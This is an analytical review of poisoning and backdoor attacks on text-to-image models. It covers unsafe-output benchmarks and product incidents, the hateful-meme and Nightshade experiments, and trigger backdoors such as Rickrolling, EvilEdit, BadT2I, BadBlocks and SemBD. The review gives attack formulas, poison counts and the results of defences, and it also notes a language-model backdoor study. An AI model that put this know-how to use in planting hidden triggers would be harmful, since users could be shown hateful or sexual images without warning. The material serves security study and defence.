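The researchers found I2P's prompts by searching a public gallery for pictures that resembled unsafe themes. Because they selected the prompts partly by their results, the benchmark does not measure how often harmless prompts produce harmful pictures. A prompt without toxic language is also not necessarily harmless, since it can still describe an injury or a nude. I2P does show that a filter for offensive words would miss most prompts of this kind. The everyday captions are better evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

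### From the first Stable Diffusion to the models of 2026

The rates above describe models from 2022 and earlier. A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023), tested several models with I2P, and every one produced inappropriate pictures. A version of Stable Diffusion tuned for sexualised pictures had an unusually high rate, as expected. So did Paella, which surprised the researchers because, like the other models, it was trained on data from LAION-5B.

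Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points a year. Nine in ten of their test prompts were written to draw out unsafe content, so the rise may reflect newer models following such prompts more faithfully. A 2023 study by Qu and colleagues hints at this explanation, since the model whose pictures matched harmful prompts least closely also produced the fewest unsafe ones. The rise therefore does not show that ordinary requests now produce more unsafe pictures.

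Comparisons between released models also cannot isolate the effect of training data. Qu and colleagues called unsafe training pictures the root cause of unsafe output, but among the four models they compared, those trained on a larger share of unsafe pictures did not produce more unsafe output. Because the models were few and also differed in design, this result neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

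Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the training set, in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe. They gave each model 1,000 safe and 9,000 adversarial prompts. As the training set became more contaminated, the unsafe share of the output rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. The whole increase came from the adversarial prompts. For safe prompts, the share stayed at about 1% at every level of contamination.

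This result is relevant to poisoning because it distinguishes general contamination from an attack on an ordinary word. The training pictures were synthetic and mostly had detailed captions, so the captions of the unsafe ones probably described them. A model trained on such pairs can learn to produce violent pictures from violent prompts without changing what it produces for "cat". Web data, which includes pornographic pictures with bland captions, may have worse effects. The experiment did not test dirty-label data.

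The 16.6% rate at zero contamination also bears on whether models need unsafe examples to produce unsafe pictures. When the researchers repeated the filtering and removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. A text encoder trained for safety lowered it to 9.6%. The researchers conclude that the generator can combine harmless elements into unsafe pictures. This supports the combination explanation for adult sexual and violent content, but they did not test that explanation for abuse imagery.

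The most recent audit, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), covers five open models and uses only provocative prompts. An automated system made these by rewriting news captions. Hate-speech prompts produced unsafe pictures in 46.0% of cases and self-harm prompts in 34.5%. Versions fine-tuned by hobbyists were especially likely to produce sexual pictures when prompted for them. Like the 17-model comparison, the audit covers open models, not the commercial services that most people use.

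### Cases in products

Evidence on commercial services comes mostly from users, employees and journalists. Wolfe and colleagues mention Lensa, a photo app that caused public outrage in 2022 by sexualising pictures of girls and women, but not of men, without their consent. They cite a journalist's first-hand account of avatars that showed her undressed. Several people had similar experiences, but such complaints cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because users with unremarkable pictures have no reason to write about them.

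In March 2024, CNBC reported that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer, a Microsoft image generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Jones had tested it in his own time, and he wrote that the prompt "car accident" sometimes returned a sexualised picture of a woman. CNBC said its journalists had recreated the kinds of scenes he described, which makes this case better verified than most. Microsoft soon blocked some of the prompts in the report. Neither Jones nor CNBC published figures on how often such images appeared, and outsiders could not inspect the model to find the cause.

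In August 2025 a journalist at The Verge reported that Grok Imagine, the picture and video generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, had made a topless video of a famous singer. The journalist's written prompt had not asked for nudity, but she had selected a preset called "spicy". This direct observation by a named reporter shows that the product lacked an effective safeguard for real people. It is poor evidence about harmless prompts, because selecting the preset was itself a request for something suggestive.

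### Other explanations for an unsafe picture

Detectors may flag women's bodies more readily than men's. To check for this, Wolfe and colleagues had two researchers label 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures of 18-year-olds. The researchers judged 75% and 88% of the women's pictures to be sexualised, and 9% and 12% of the men's. The detector flagged 47% of the women's and 3% of the men's. It missed many pictures of both sexes, but proportionally more of the men's, so it exaggerated a real bias. The women's rate was about 16 times the men's by the detector's count, but seven or eight times by the researchers' labels. Ghosh and Caliskan used the same detector and cite this check, but the check did not cover differences between nationalities.

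False alarms matter most when unsafe pictures are rare. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that their combined classifiers have a false-positive rate of roughly 9% on I2P, so most of the 39% of images flagged there are still unsafe. If fewer than 1% of the images generated from everyday captions were unsafe, a similar error rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Testers of a commercial service may not know what prompt the generator received. The service can rewrite a prompt before passing it on, as OpenAI's did with DALL·E 3, and this can add details that the user never requested. Wolfe and colleagues left OpenAI's original DALL·E out of their experiments because it included unknown measures against bias. An unexpected picture from such a service could come from the rewriting, the model or a failed filter.

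An unsafe picture alone therefore does not prove tampering. Qu and colleagues measured a rate of 0.27% for Stable Diffusion. At that rate, someone who makes 100 pictures from everyday captions has about a 24% chance of getting at least one that the classifier would flag, if the pictures are independent. Repeated unsafe pictures are not proof either, since some I2P prompts produced inappropriate pictures almost every time on a model that nobody had attacked.

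A better test is to run the suspect model and a trusted copy of the original on the same prompts and starting noise, and look for a difference that appears only when the prompts contain particular words. Even then, an investigator would need to know what the model was for, because hobbyists openly fine-tune many models to produce sexual pictures.

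## Experiments that attach unsafe images to ordinary words

In a laboratory experiment, researchers poison a model themselves and keep an untouched copy, so they can attribute differences between the two to the poison. Wu and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on unsafe pictures. They posted a first version of their paper in 2023 and presented it at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in August 2025.

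### Four memes and a photo of a cat

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on dirty-label data that paired variants of a hateful meme with a harmless caption. Each training set contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 pairs and used one of four memes: Happy Merchant (an antisemitic caricature), Pepe the Frog, Porky or Sheeeit. Every caption was "a photo of a cat" or, in a second series, "a photo of a dog". After each run, the researchers generated 100 pictures from the same phrase and scored their similarity to the original meme.

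The researchers chose memes partly because safety checkers often miss them. To limit misuse, they did not pair any meme with a word associated with the people it attacks.

Five pairs were enough for Happy Merchant, which reached 77.31% similarity, but Pepe the Frog reached only 52.85%, a score that unrelated pictures can also reach. The attack still visibly changed some of the Pepe pictures, which showed cartoon cats instead of realistic ones. With 50 pairs, the cats' ears and whiskers had almost disappeared and the frog's red lips stood out. With 20 pairs, the pictures closely resembled the intended meme in all four cases. The researchers suspect that the model learns the features of some memes more easily than others, but did not investigate why.

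The choice of word also affected the results. Five Pepe pairs with the word "dog" gave 49.32% similarity, while five with "cartoon frog" gave 84.86%. The model's usual images of a cartoon frog are already close to the meme, so training has less to change. This restricts an attacker who has few poisoned pairs, because the easiest words to poison may not be words the intended victims type.

There is less evidence for sexual pictures. Wu and colleagues poisoned a model so that the prompt "a photo of a cat" produced pictures of naked women, while "a photo of a dog" still produced dogs. They present randomly selected examples but give no success rate or similarity score, so the test shows that the attack can work with sexual content but not how reliably.

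### The leak to other words

The simplest version of the attack was easy to notice. After training on 20 pairs of Happy Merchant pictures with the cat caption, the model also produced meme-like pictures for "dog", "truck" and "airplane", and FID rose from 40.404 to 91.853. More poison did more damage, raising FID in one series from 46.80 with 5 pairs to 160.26 with 50.

To explain the leak, Wu and colleagues measured how closely the untouched model associates two concepts. They generated 100 pictures for each prompt and compared every picture in one set with every picture in the other:

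$$S(p_q, p_t) = \frac{1}{|I_q|\,|I_t|}\sum_{i \in I_q}\sum_{j \in I_t}\text{sim}(i,j)$$

Here $p_t$ is the poisoned prompt, $p_q$ the prompt under test, $I_t$ and $I_q$ the two sets of pictures, and sim the cosine similarity of two pictures' vectors. The closer a word was to the poisoned one, the more its pictures resembled the meme. Even the model's pictures of trucks were similar enough to its pictures of cats for the poison to spread.

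The comparison covers only four words. Also, the leak score is the raw similarity between a word's pictures and the meme, so part of the ordering could have existed before the poisoning.

A larger test supports the same pattern. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, describe a tool that artists can apply to their pictures before posting them online, to deter companies from training on them without permission. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to confuse ordinary concepts, for example by drawing a cat when the prompt asks for a dog. The substitutes are harmless, but the attack needs no trigger and acts on everyday words, as the meme attack does. The researchers measured how far other words lay from the poisoned one in the text encoder's space, and how often a CLIP classifier failed to recognise the requested concept in the pictures from SDXL:

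| Distance from the poisoned word | Concepts tested (average) | Failures with 100 poisoned pairs | Failures with 300 poisoned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The rate in the last row is no higher than the failure rate of unpoisoned models, which was under 8%. However, distance between words does not capture every connection. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures for a prompt that named Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, without mentioning fantasy. Pictures in the style of Van Gogh were largely unaffected.

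The two studies had different results for distant words, since the meme experiment also affected images of trucks and airplanes. The difference is probably due to the rest of the training data. Shan and colleagues mixed their poison with 100,000 ordinary pairs, which would have preserved the model's normal output for unrelated words, whereas Wu and colleagues at first trained only on poison.

### Why one clean picture of a dog narrows the leak

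Wu and colleagues then added a single correctly captioned picture of a dog to the 20 poisoned pairs. The model generated dogs for "dog" again, and its outputs for the truck and airplane prompts also recovered. FID fell to 49.375 for Happy Merchant and was within about 2.2 points of the original model's score for the other three memes. The cat prompt still produced the meme, although its similarity score dropped by 5.39%.

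Clean examples have to be close to the poisoned concept to have this effect. With ten clean pictures of a cartoon car, the dog prompt still scored 80.16% for similarity to the meme, almost as high as the cat prompt's 81.19%.

If every caption in the training set is "a photo of a cat", the data doesn't show which part of the caption goes with the meme. Training can attach the meme to cats, to animals in general or to the phrase "a photo of a". *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) uses a simple regression model to explain a similar ambiguity in language models, and the same explanation applies here.

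As an illustration, suppose that the strength of the meme in a picture is the sum of three weights: one for the phrase, one for "animal" and one for the particular noun. Training has to reach 1 for each poisoned prompt and 0 for each clean one, and otherwise keeps the sum of the squared weights as small as possible. With poison alone,

$$w_{\text{phrase}} + w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{cat}} = 1,$$

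and the smallest solution gives each weight one third. A dog prompt shares two of these weights and a truck prompt shares one. Adding a clean dog requires $w_{\text{phrase}} + w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}} = 0$, which moves most of the effect onto the word "cat". A clean car, which shares only the phrase, leaves the "animal" weight free to carry the meme.

| Training data in the illustration | "cat" | "dog" | "truck" |
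|---|---|---|---|
| Poison only | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Poison and a clean dog | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Poison and a clean car | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A real network has hundreds of millions of weights and no separate weight for "animal", so the illustration's specific numbers are not meaningful, but it reproduces the order of the results, including the failure of the car pictures.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can strengthen a poison. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 pictures that had a white patch and were falsely labelled "7". The patch then made the classifier misread other digits as 7 in 9.8% of cases. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%, because the contrast taught the classifier to rely on the patch. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore underestimate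 its effect once it is mixed with clean data. Clarke and colleagues worked with language models and this classifier, not with image generators. In the meme experiment, the clean dog slightly weakened the attack, so that result supports only the narrowing effect.

### What squared error does with conflicting pictures

The training loss described earlier is a squared gap, and a squared gap has a simple best answer. If the correct value $X$ varies and the network has to give one estimate $a$, then

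$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-a)^2\big] = \text{Var}(X) + \big(\mathbb{E}[X]-a\big)^2$$

The first term, the variance, doesn't depend on the estimate. The second term reaches its minimum, zero, when $a$ equals the average of $X$. Squared-error training therefore pulls each prediction towards the average of the answers paired with that input.

For a diffusion model the input is the noisy latent $z_t$, the step $t$ and the caption $c$. Suppose that a share $q$ of the pictures with this caption is poison. The best estimate of the noise is then

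$$\epsilon^*(z_t,t,c) = (1-w)\,\epsilon_{\text{clean}} + w\,\epsilon_{\text{poison}}, \qquad w = \frac{q\,p_{\text{poison}}(z_t)}{q\,p_{\text{poison}}(z_t) + (1-q)\,p_{\text{clean}}(z_t)}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{clean}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{poison}}$ are the average noise for each kind of picture, and the two $p$ terms express how likely each kind is to produce this latent. At the start of generation the latent is almost pure noise and fits both kinds equally well, so $w$ is about $q$. As the picture takes shape, $w$ moves towards 0 or 1. A perfectly trained model would therefore return the poison in a share $q$ of its pictures, instead of blending a little of it into every one.

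In the meme experiment, $q$ was 1 because every cat caption in the fine-tuning set was paired with a meme. Any cat features left in the generated pictures came from earlier training that the new pairs had not yet overwritten. This would explain why the pictures were mixed after five pairs and had almost no cats after fifty.

The average for a caption includes only pictures paired with that caption or, in a real network, with similar captions. If a dataset of a million pairs has 1,000 clean pairs showing a particular concept, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned pairs for that concept, the poison makes up about 0.01% of the dataset but about 9% of the concept's 1,100 pairs. The other 999,000 pairs do little to reduce the poison's effect on that concept.

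### Concept share in real training data

Shan and colleagues measured how often individual concepts appear in real training data by counting nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B with 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. Even "dog" appeared with only about 0.1%. When they also counted related words, such as "puppy" for "dog", over 92% of the concepts still each accounted for less than 0.2% of the data.

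They then tested plain dirty-label poisoning on a model trained from scratch on a million image-text pairs. They attacked 121 concepts, which had an average of 2,260 related clean pairs each. Adding 500 mislabelled pairs produced wrong pictures 77% of the time according to a CLIP classifier and 82% according to human raters. With 1,000 pairs, the rates were 92% and 98%. Concepts with less clean data were easier to corrupt. A count that included related words predicted the difficulty better than a count of the concept's own word alone.

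These rates are well above those expected from the averaging argument. If a concept has 2,260 clean pairs and 500 poisoned ones, the poisoned pairs make up 18% of the total, so an ideal model would go wrong about 18% of the time. The measured rates are higher partly because they count any picture that fails to show the requested concept, including a garbled one. Another reason is that real training does not produce an ideal model. Shan and colleagues argue that clean pictures vary so much that their effects on the weights partly cancel out, while poisoned pairs can all change the weights in the same direction.

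The results for pretrained models look more surprising. These models had already seen an average of 986,000 clean pairs for each concept, but 750 mislabelled pairs corrupted about 85% of their pictures. This may be because the researchers continued training on new data only. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of a new batch of 100,000 pairs, there are about 100 clean dog pairs and 750 poisoned ones, so 88% of the dog pairs are poisoned. This calculation is rough because it ignores related words, and the paper's appendix gives the batch size as 50,000. Still, it suggests that extensive clean training offers limited protection once a developer updates the model on new data.

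The Nightshade tool needs fewer image-caption pairs than plain mislabelling. It takes a picture that fits its caption, such as a dog, and alters the pixels slightly so that the generator's image encoder represents it as a cat, though people still see a dog. After training on 50 such pairs, between 70% and 80% of the generated pictures were wrong, and after 200, more than 84% were.

Shan and colleagues also poisoned 250 concepts in a single SDXL model, using 100 pairs for each. FID worsened from 15.0 to 39.6, even though most of the test prompts were unrelated to the attack. With 500 poisoned concepts, the model drew little more than noise. *Awakening the Hydra* attributes this kind of collapse, which it calls implosion, partly to poisoned concepts whose cross-attention falls on the same regions of the picture. An attacker who wanted hateful pictures for hundreds of everyday words might therefore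 end up with a model too damaged for anyone to deploy.

### Whether more data protects a word

Shan and colleagues found that the number of poisoned pairs needed for 90% success on a given concept rose linearly with the amount of related clean data, averaging about 2% of that amount. If this held for a model trained on all of LAION-Aesthetic, poisoning "alien" would take about 1,400 pairs, because the word and its related words cover 0.012% of the data. Poisoning "portrait", at 3.28%, would take almost 400,000. Both figures extrapolate from models trained on about a million pairs to a dataset 600 times larger, and Shan and colleagues did not train a model of that size to check them.

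Work on language models seems at first to contradict the straight line. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

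The two findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on how much clean data there is for the attacked word. A larger dataset has more clean examples of an ordinary word like "cat", which would make the word harder to poison. A made-up trigger phrase hardly ever occurs in clean text, so a larger dataset would not protect against a backdoor that uses one. This is an inference, because there seems to be no published experiment that trains image generators on datasets of very different sizes and counts the poisoned samples needed to attack each one.

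The closest evidence from image models concerns CLIP. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) reports that 1,000 altered pictures, or 0.00025% of a training set, made a CLIP-type model misclassify chosen pictures in 60% of cases. The attack targeted how the model labels particular pictures, so it does not show how many altered picture-caption pairs would change what a generator draws for a common word.

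### Harmless training after the attack

Wu and colleagues tested whether a service could accidentally remove the poison through ordinary fine-tuning. They took a model poisoned to produce the Happy Merchant meme for "cat" and trained it on ten pictures to draw a cartoon car in the style of a film character. The model learned to draw the car, but its pictures for the cat prompt still had over 75% similarity to the meme.

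This was a mild test, because it used ten pictures of a concept far from cats. By the reasoning above, clean pictures of cats would be a much stronger remedy, and the researchers recommend them once the affected prompt is known. The service owner's difficulty is finding that prompt among all the words users might type.

In a longer test, Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pairs and then continued training it on 200,000 randomly chosen clean ones. The attack weakened but still succeeded 84% of the time. A random sample of that size would contain some clean examples of most common concepts, so this is better evidence that the damage persists, although this test too used harmless images in place of unsafe ones.

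### How far the meme results carry

The attacker in the meme experiment fully controls the fine-tuning. Shan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who can only plant pictures on the web, but their attack made prompts for dogs produce cats and prompts for cars produce cows. Neither study shows that this weaker attacker could attach sexual or hateful pictures to a common word. Explicit pictures would also have to get past the filters that many developers use to remove sexual content before training.

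Prompts in the meme experiment contained a single concept. Adding an adjective such as "popular" changed the similarity score by about one point, but the researchers left prompts that ask for several things at once, which are common, for later work. Nightshade offers some evidence that poisoning can also work on such prompts. Across more than 300 varied prompts per concept, such as a dog in the Amazon rainforest or a dog in the style of Van Gogh, the poisoned model failed at least 89% of the time for each type of prompt.

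The experiments used old models. Wu and colleagues repeated the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 and got similarity scores of 82.37%, 80.93% and 79.70%. They believe it would also work on closed commercial models, because those also use vectors from the text to guide the picture. They could not test this, and the argument shows only that such models have the same kind of weakness. It doesn't show how many pairs the attack would need or whether the company's own checks would catch the result.

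Wu and colleagues used software rather than people to judge the memes, partly because human judges would have had to look at hateful symbols. The harm depends on whether a member of the targeted group recognises the symbol, which a similarity score cannot measure. Other trigger-free experiments have used human judges. Shan and colleagues had 185 participants rate pictures, and these ratings generally showed the attacks to be more successful than the classifier's results did. In *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), where the poisoned model inserts a company's logo without any trigger, people inspected the training pictures for signs of manipulation and checked whether the logo appeared in the output.

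### Filters and the challenges to Nightshade

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) notes that dirty-label data is easier to detect and filter because the captions don't match the pictures. Shan and colleagues compared detection rates for mislabelled and Nightshade pairs, using a program that scores how well a caption matches its picture. At a setting that rejected 10% of clean pairs, the program caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs but only 47% of the Nightshade pairs. Removing the detected Nightshade pairs cut the attack's success by less than 4 percentage points, because enough poison remained.

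Replacing all captions with machine-written ones did not help much either. The captioning program usually labeled an altered image of a dog as a dog, which restored the poisoned pairing of image and caption. *The Alignment Illusion* also warns that an attacker who poisons the captioning program can corrupt the training data of every generator that relies on it.

Later researchers found better countermeasures. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a system on publicly available examples of protected pictures to recognise and subtract the alterations. According to the University of Cambridge, it identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed the protection. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied LightShed to a separate set of pictures and got a detection rate of 93.8% for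 Nightshade but only 50.0% for Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style. Nightshade seems to leave a more recognisable pattern because it has to change the concept the model associates with the picture.

Another approach is to change the generator's image encoder. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) trained an encoder that is less sensitive to small pixel changes, then fine-tuned a diffusion model on 10,000 pictures with varying amounts of Nightshade poison. The paper reports that the new encoder made the model more resistant. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that developers may not need a special tool, since ordinary AI image editors can remove protective alterations.

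These results weaken the case that a few hundred Nightshade pictures on the web would corrupt a careful developer's model. They apply less to the meme attack, which hides nothing in the pixels. A caption check could expose that attack's image-caption pairs, but only if someone other than the attacker sees the training data. A customer who downloads a finished checkpoint doesn't see that data.

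## Experiments that hide unsafe images behind a trigger

A backdoor puts innocent users at risk when its trigger is something they might include in a prompt by chance.

One such trigger is a look-alike character. Some Cyrillic and Greek letters look the same as Latin ones, but computers store them under different codes, so a text encoder treats them as different input. People who write in English rarely type these letters, but they may paste a prompt that contains one. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) warns that an attacker could spread such prompts online or offer a prompt-rewriting tool that inserts the character.

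If the trigger is a common phrase, users can activate the backdoor on their own. In *EvilEdit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary adjective and noun as a trigger and warned that unsuspecting users could see violent or erotic pictures. A trigger can also be a meaning that people can express in many different words, such as an animal chasing an insect in a garden.

Some published triggers pose much less risk of this kind. In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier attacks for relying on unnatural prompts that people find hard to read. However well such prompts work in the laboratory, users are unlikely to type them by accident.

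The share $r$ of ordinary prompts that return the hidden picture is roughly

$$r = P(T)\,s + P(N)\,f$$

where $P(T)$ is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, $s$ the attack success rate, $P(N)$ the share that come close to the trigger without containing it, and $f$ the rate at which those near misses activate the backdoor. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and the attack always works. A service that makes a million pictures a day would then return the hidden picture 100 times a day. If near misses are ten times as common and one in ten activates the backdoor, they add another 100. Laboratory studies measure $s$, and some measure $f$, but $P(T)$ and $P(N)$ depend on what people type.

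### Two competing aims

In a general form, an attacker who wants the target for triggered prompts and normal pictures for all others looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$d\big(f_\theta(p \oplus t),\, f_0(p^{*})\big) + \lambda\, d\big(f_\theta(p),\, f_0(p)\big)$$

$f_0$ is the original model or one of its parts, $f_\theta$ is the altered version, $p$ is an ordinary prompt, $p \oplus t$ is the same prompt with the trigger, $p^{*}$ is a description of the target, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The first term promotes the hidden behaviour, the second promotes normal behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

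The attack must produce the hidden picture when the trigger is present and preserve normal behaviour otherwise, and these aims compete because both depend on the same model weights. If $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the normal-behaviour term, is too small, the hidden picture also appears for similar prompts that lack the trigger. If it is too large, the trigger becomes unreliable. Some attackers include this term in the training loss, while others preserve normal behaviour by leaving most of the model unchanged.

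### Rickrolling and the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues changed only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion. The denoising network draws whatever the encoder's vectors describe, so if the encoder turns a prompt containing the trigger into the vectors for a different description, the network draws that description instead.

The researchers kept one copy of the encoder unchanged as a reference. They trained a second copy to give triggered prompts the vectors that the reference gives the target description, and to give clean prompts the same vectors as before. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder, which is public, and a collection of English sentences. The training used no pictures and took less than two minutes on one graphics processor.

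One version of the attack replaces the whole picture. Another changes a single attribute, for example by turning a colour picture black and white. The researchers measured how well the pictures matched the target description rather than reporting an attack success rate, which they think describes an image generator's behaviour poorly. They found that triggers still reliably produced the intended content when one encoder held 32 backdoors. The encoder did only slightly worse on a standard image-recognition test.

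The attack sometimes left parts of the original subject in the picture, and some prompts needed more than one look-alike character. The appearance of celebrities was also hard to change. A poisoned encoder can affect other software too. When the researchers put theirs into a search tool for LAION-5B, the triggers made the tool return pictures close to the hidden targets.

### EvilEdit and cross-attention

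EvilEdit alters the matrices that turn the prompt's vectors into keys and values. For each matrix $W$, Wang and colleagues look for a replacement $W^{*}$ that minimises

$$\lVert W^{*}c_{tr} - W c_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W^{*} - W\rVert_F^2$$

where $c_{tr}$ represents the trigger and $c_{ta}$ the target. The first term makes the trigger produce the keys and values of the target, and the second keeps the change to the matrix small. This problem has an exact solution, so the attacker does not need to train anything. If a single vector represents the trigger, setting the derivative to zero gives

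$$W^{*} = W + \frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{T}}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2 + \lambda}$$

For any other word with vector $x$, the change in its key or value is proportional to $c_{tr}^{T}x$, which measures how much $x$ overlaps with the trigger's vector. Words with no overlap are unaffected, but words that resemble the trigger move towards the target. The individual words in a trigger phrase are especially prone to this shift, so Wang and colleagues add a list of protected words whose keys and values must stay the same.

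The attacker needs the model's weights but no data. The edit takes about a second on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2% of the parameters. The researchers report success rates of up to 100%, and up to 90% after 1,500 steps of further fine-tuning. A variant first converts a picture into a vector, so the attacker can choose a target that is hard to describe in words.

### BadT2I and the denoising network

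In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) trained the denoising network on manipulated image-caption pairs. Their attack, BadT2I, can make the model paste a small picture into a corner of the image, swap one object for another, or change the style.

To make the generator draw a cat when a prompt contained "dog" and the trigger, the researchers took pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They then trained the network to make the same predictions for these altered captions as an unmodified copy made for the original ones. They also trained it to match the copy on clean dog captions, to preserve its normal behaviour. The swap used 500 pictures in total, but the attacker also has to control the training procedure, so planting pictures on the web would not be enough.

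The pasted picture appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of attempts. Object swaps succeeded in 65.8% and 73.0%, and style changes in 60.1% to 75.7%. FID stayed between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model. A triggered request for a puppy produced a kitten, although no training caption had mentioned puppies, so the network had learned to relate meanings, not just to substitute words.

The main trigger was an invisible character. When the researchers used an everyday three-word phrase instead, prompts containing only some of its words also produced the hidden picture. They corrected this by training the network to behave normally on incomplete versions of the phrase. The clean dog picture in the meme experiment worked in a similar way.

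Ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor even after 10,000 steps. It disappeared quickly when the researchers fine-tuned on normal pictures with the trigger at the start of some captions, but a user would have to discover the trigger first.

### Personalisation attacks

Personalisation teaches a model a particular subject, such as someone's own dog, from a few pictures. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues turned this into an attack by supplying pictures that did not match their prompts. In one example, the pictures show a pink backpack but the prompt calls it a dog.

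The attacker controls the fine-tuning, which can take minutes and requires several pictures or even one. The hidden subject can be very specific. The researchers note that a picture of a particular president is likely to cause more trouble than one of an unspecified person.

The result depends on how the method handles words. Textual Inversion, a common personalisation technique, adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns a vector for it without changing the denoising network. The backdoor can activate only if the prompt contains that entry, but the attacker can build the entry from ordinary words that a user might type.

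Another technique, DreamBooth, keeps the existing dictionary and retrains the denoising network. If the trigger includes "dog" but the pictures show a car, the network ends up linking the phrase to both dogs, from its earlier training, and the new car. Huang and colleagues explain that it therefore sometimes produces a dog and sometimes the car, and they recommend the new-entry version as more effective. Their explanation fits the averaging argument for conflicting captions.

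### BadBlocks and selected layers

BadT2I trains the whole denoising network, but an attacker can change much less. The network first shrinks the latent and later enlarges it. *BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trains only selected layers in the enlarging half, called upsampling blocks. This changes 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters, or 1.7%, compared with 859 million for BadT2I and 123 million for Rickrolling.

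The attacker still needs a mixture of clean and poisoned pairs and control of the fine-tuning. The researchers found that training took about 30% of the memory and 20% of the time that BadT2I needed. The trigger worked in more than 99.8% of attempts on three versions of Stable Diffusion, judged by how closely the pictures resembled the chosen target. FID rose from 17.98 to 18.78 on one model and fell on the other two.

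Altering more blocks did not always help, and altering too many made the backdoor less effective. Because so few weights were trained, the model also drew detailed targets poorly when less than 10% of the training data was poisoned. *STEDiff* also reports redundancy in backdoor attacks on diffusion models. These findings make inspections less reliable if they assume a backdoor must change a large part of the model.

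### A meaning as the trigger

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemBD, an attack whose trigger is a combination of a subject, an action, an object and a scene rather than a fixed word. It is partly meant to defeat detectors that search word by word for a trigger.

SemBD changes the key and value matrices, as EvilEdit does, but trains them on several sentences with the same meaning. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, and a matrix turns similar vectors into similar keys and values:

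$$\lVert Wc - Wc'\rVert \le \lVert W\rVert\,\lVert c-c'\rVert$$

If a prompt activates the backdoor, a close paraphrase is likely to activate it too. The researchers tested 100 new paraphrases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported 100% success. On SDXL, the average success rate across five combinations of trigger and target was 99.63%.

Innocent users could also activate the backdoor by accident if their prompts partly match the trigger. Without protection against partial matches, SemBD fired on 77.78% of incomplete prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 80.85% on SDXL. Training the model to behave normally on fragments of the trigger sentences reduced these rates to 3.04% and 5.72%. Stronger protection made the trigger less reliable on SDXL, where its success rate fell to 72.56% in one test.

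The low rates may be optimistic, because the researchers built the test prompts from the same kind of fragments that they had used for protection. Their more detailed test gave higher figures:

| What the prompt describes | Activation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Activation on SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger without its subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Trigger without its action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Trigger without its object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
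| Trigger without its scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| A similar but different meaning | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Something unrelated | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A user who describes the right animal and action but mentions no garden could therefore still activate the backdoor. People probably write such shorter prompts more often than prompts with all four elements, so partial matches could cause much of the accidental exposure.

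### The attacks compared

| Attack | Part altered | What the attacker needs | Result reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | The encoder and English sentences | Reliable targets with 32 backdoors; no success rate |
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices | The model's weights | Up to 100% success |
| BadT2I | Whole denoising network | Control of training and captioned pictures | 60.1% to 98.8% success, depending on the target |
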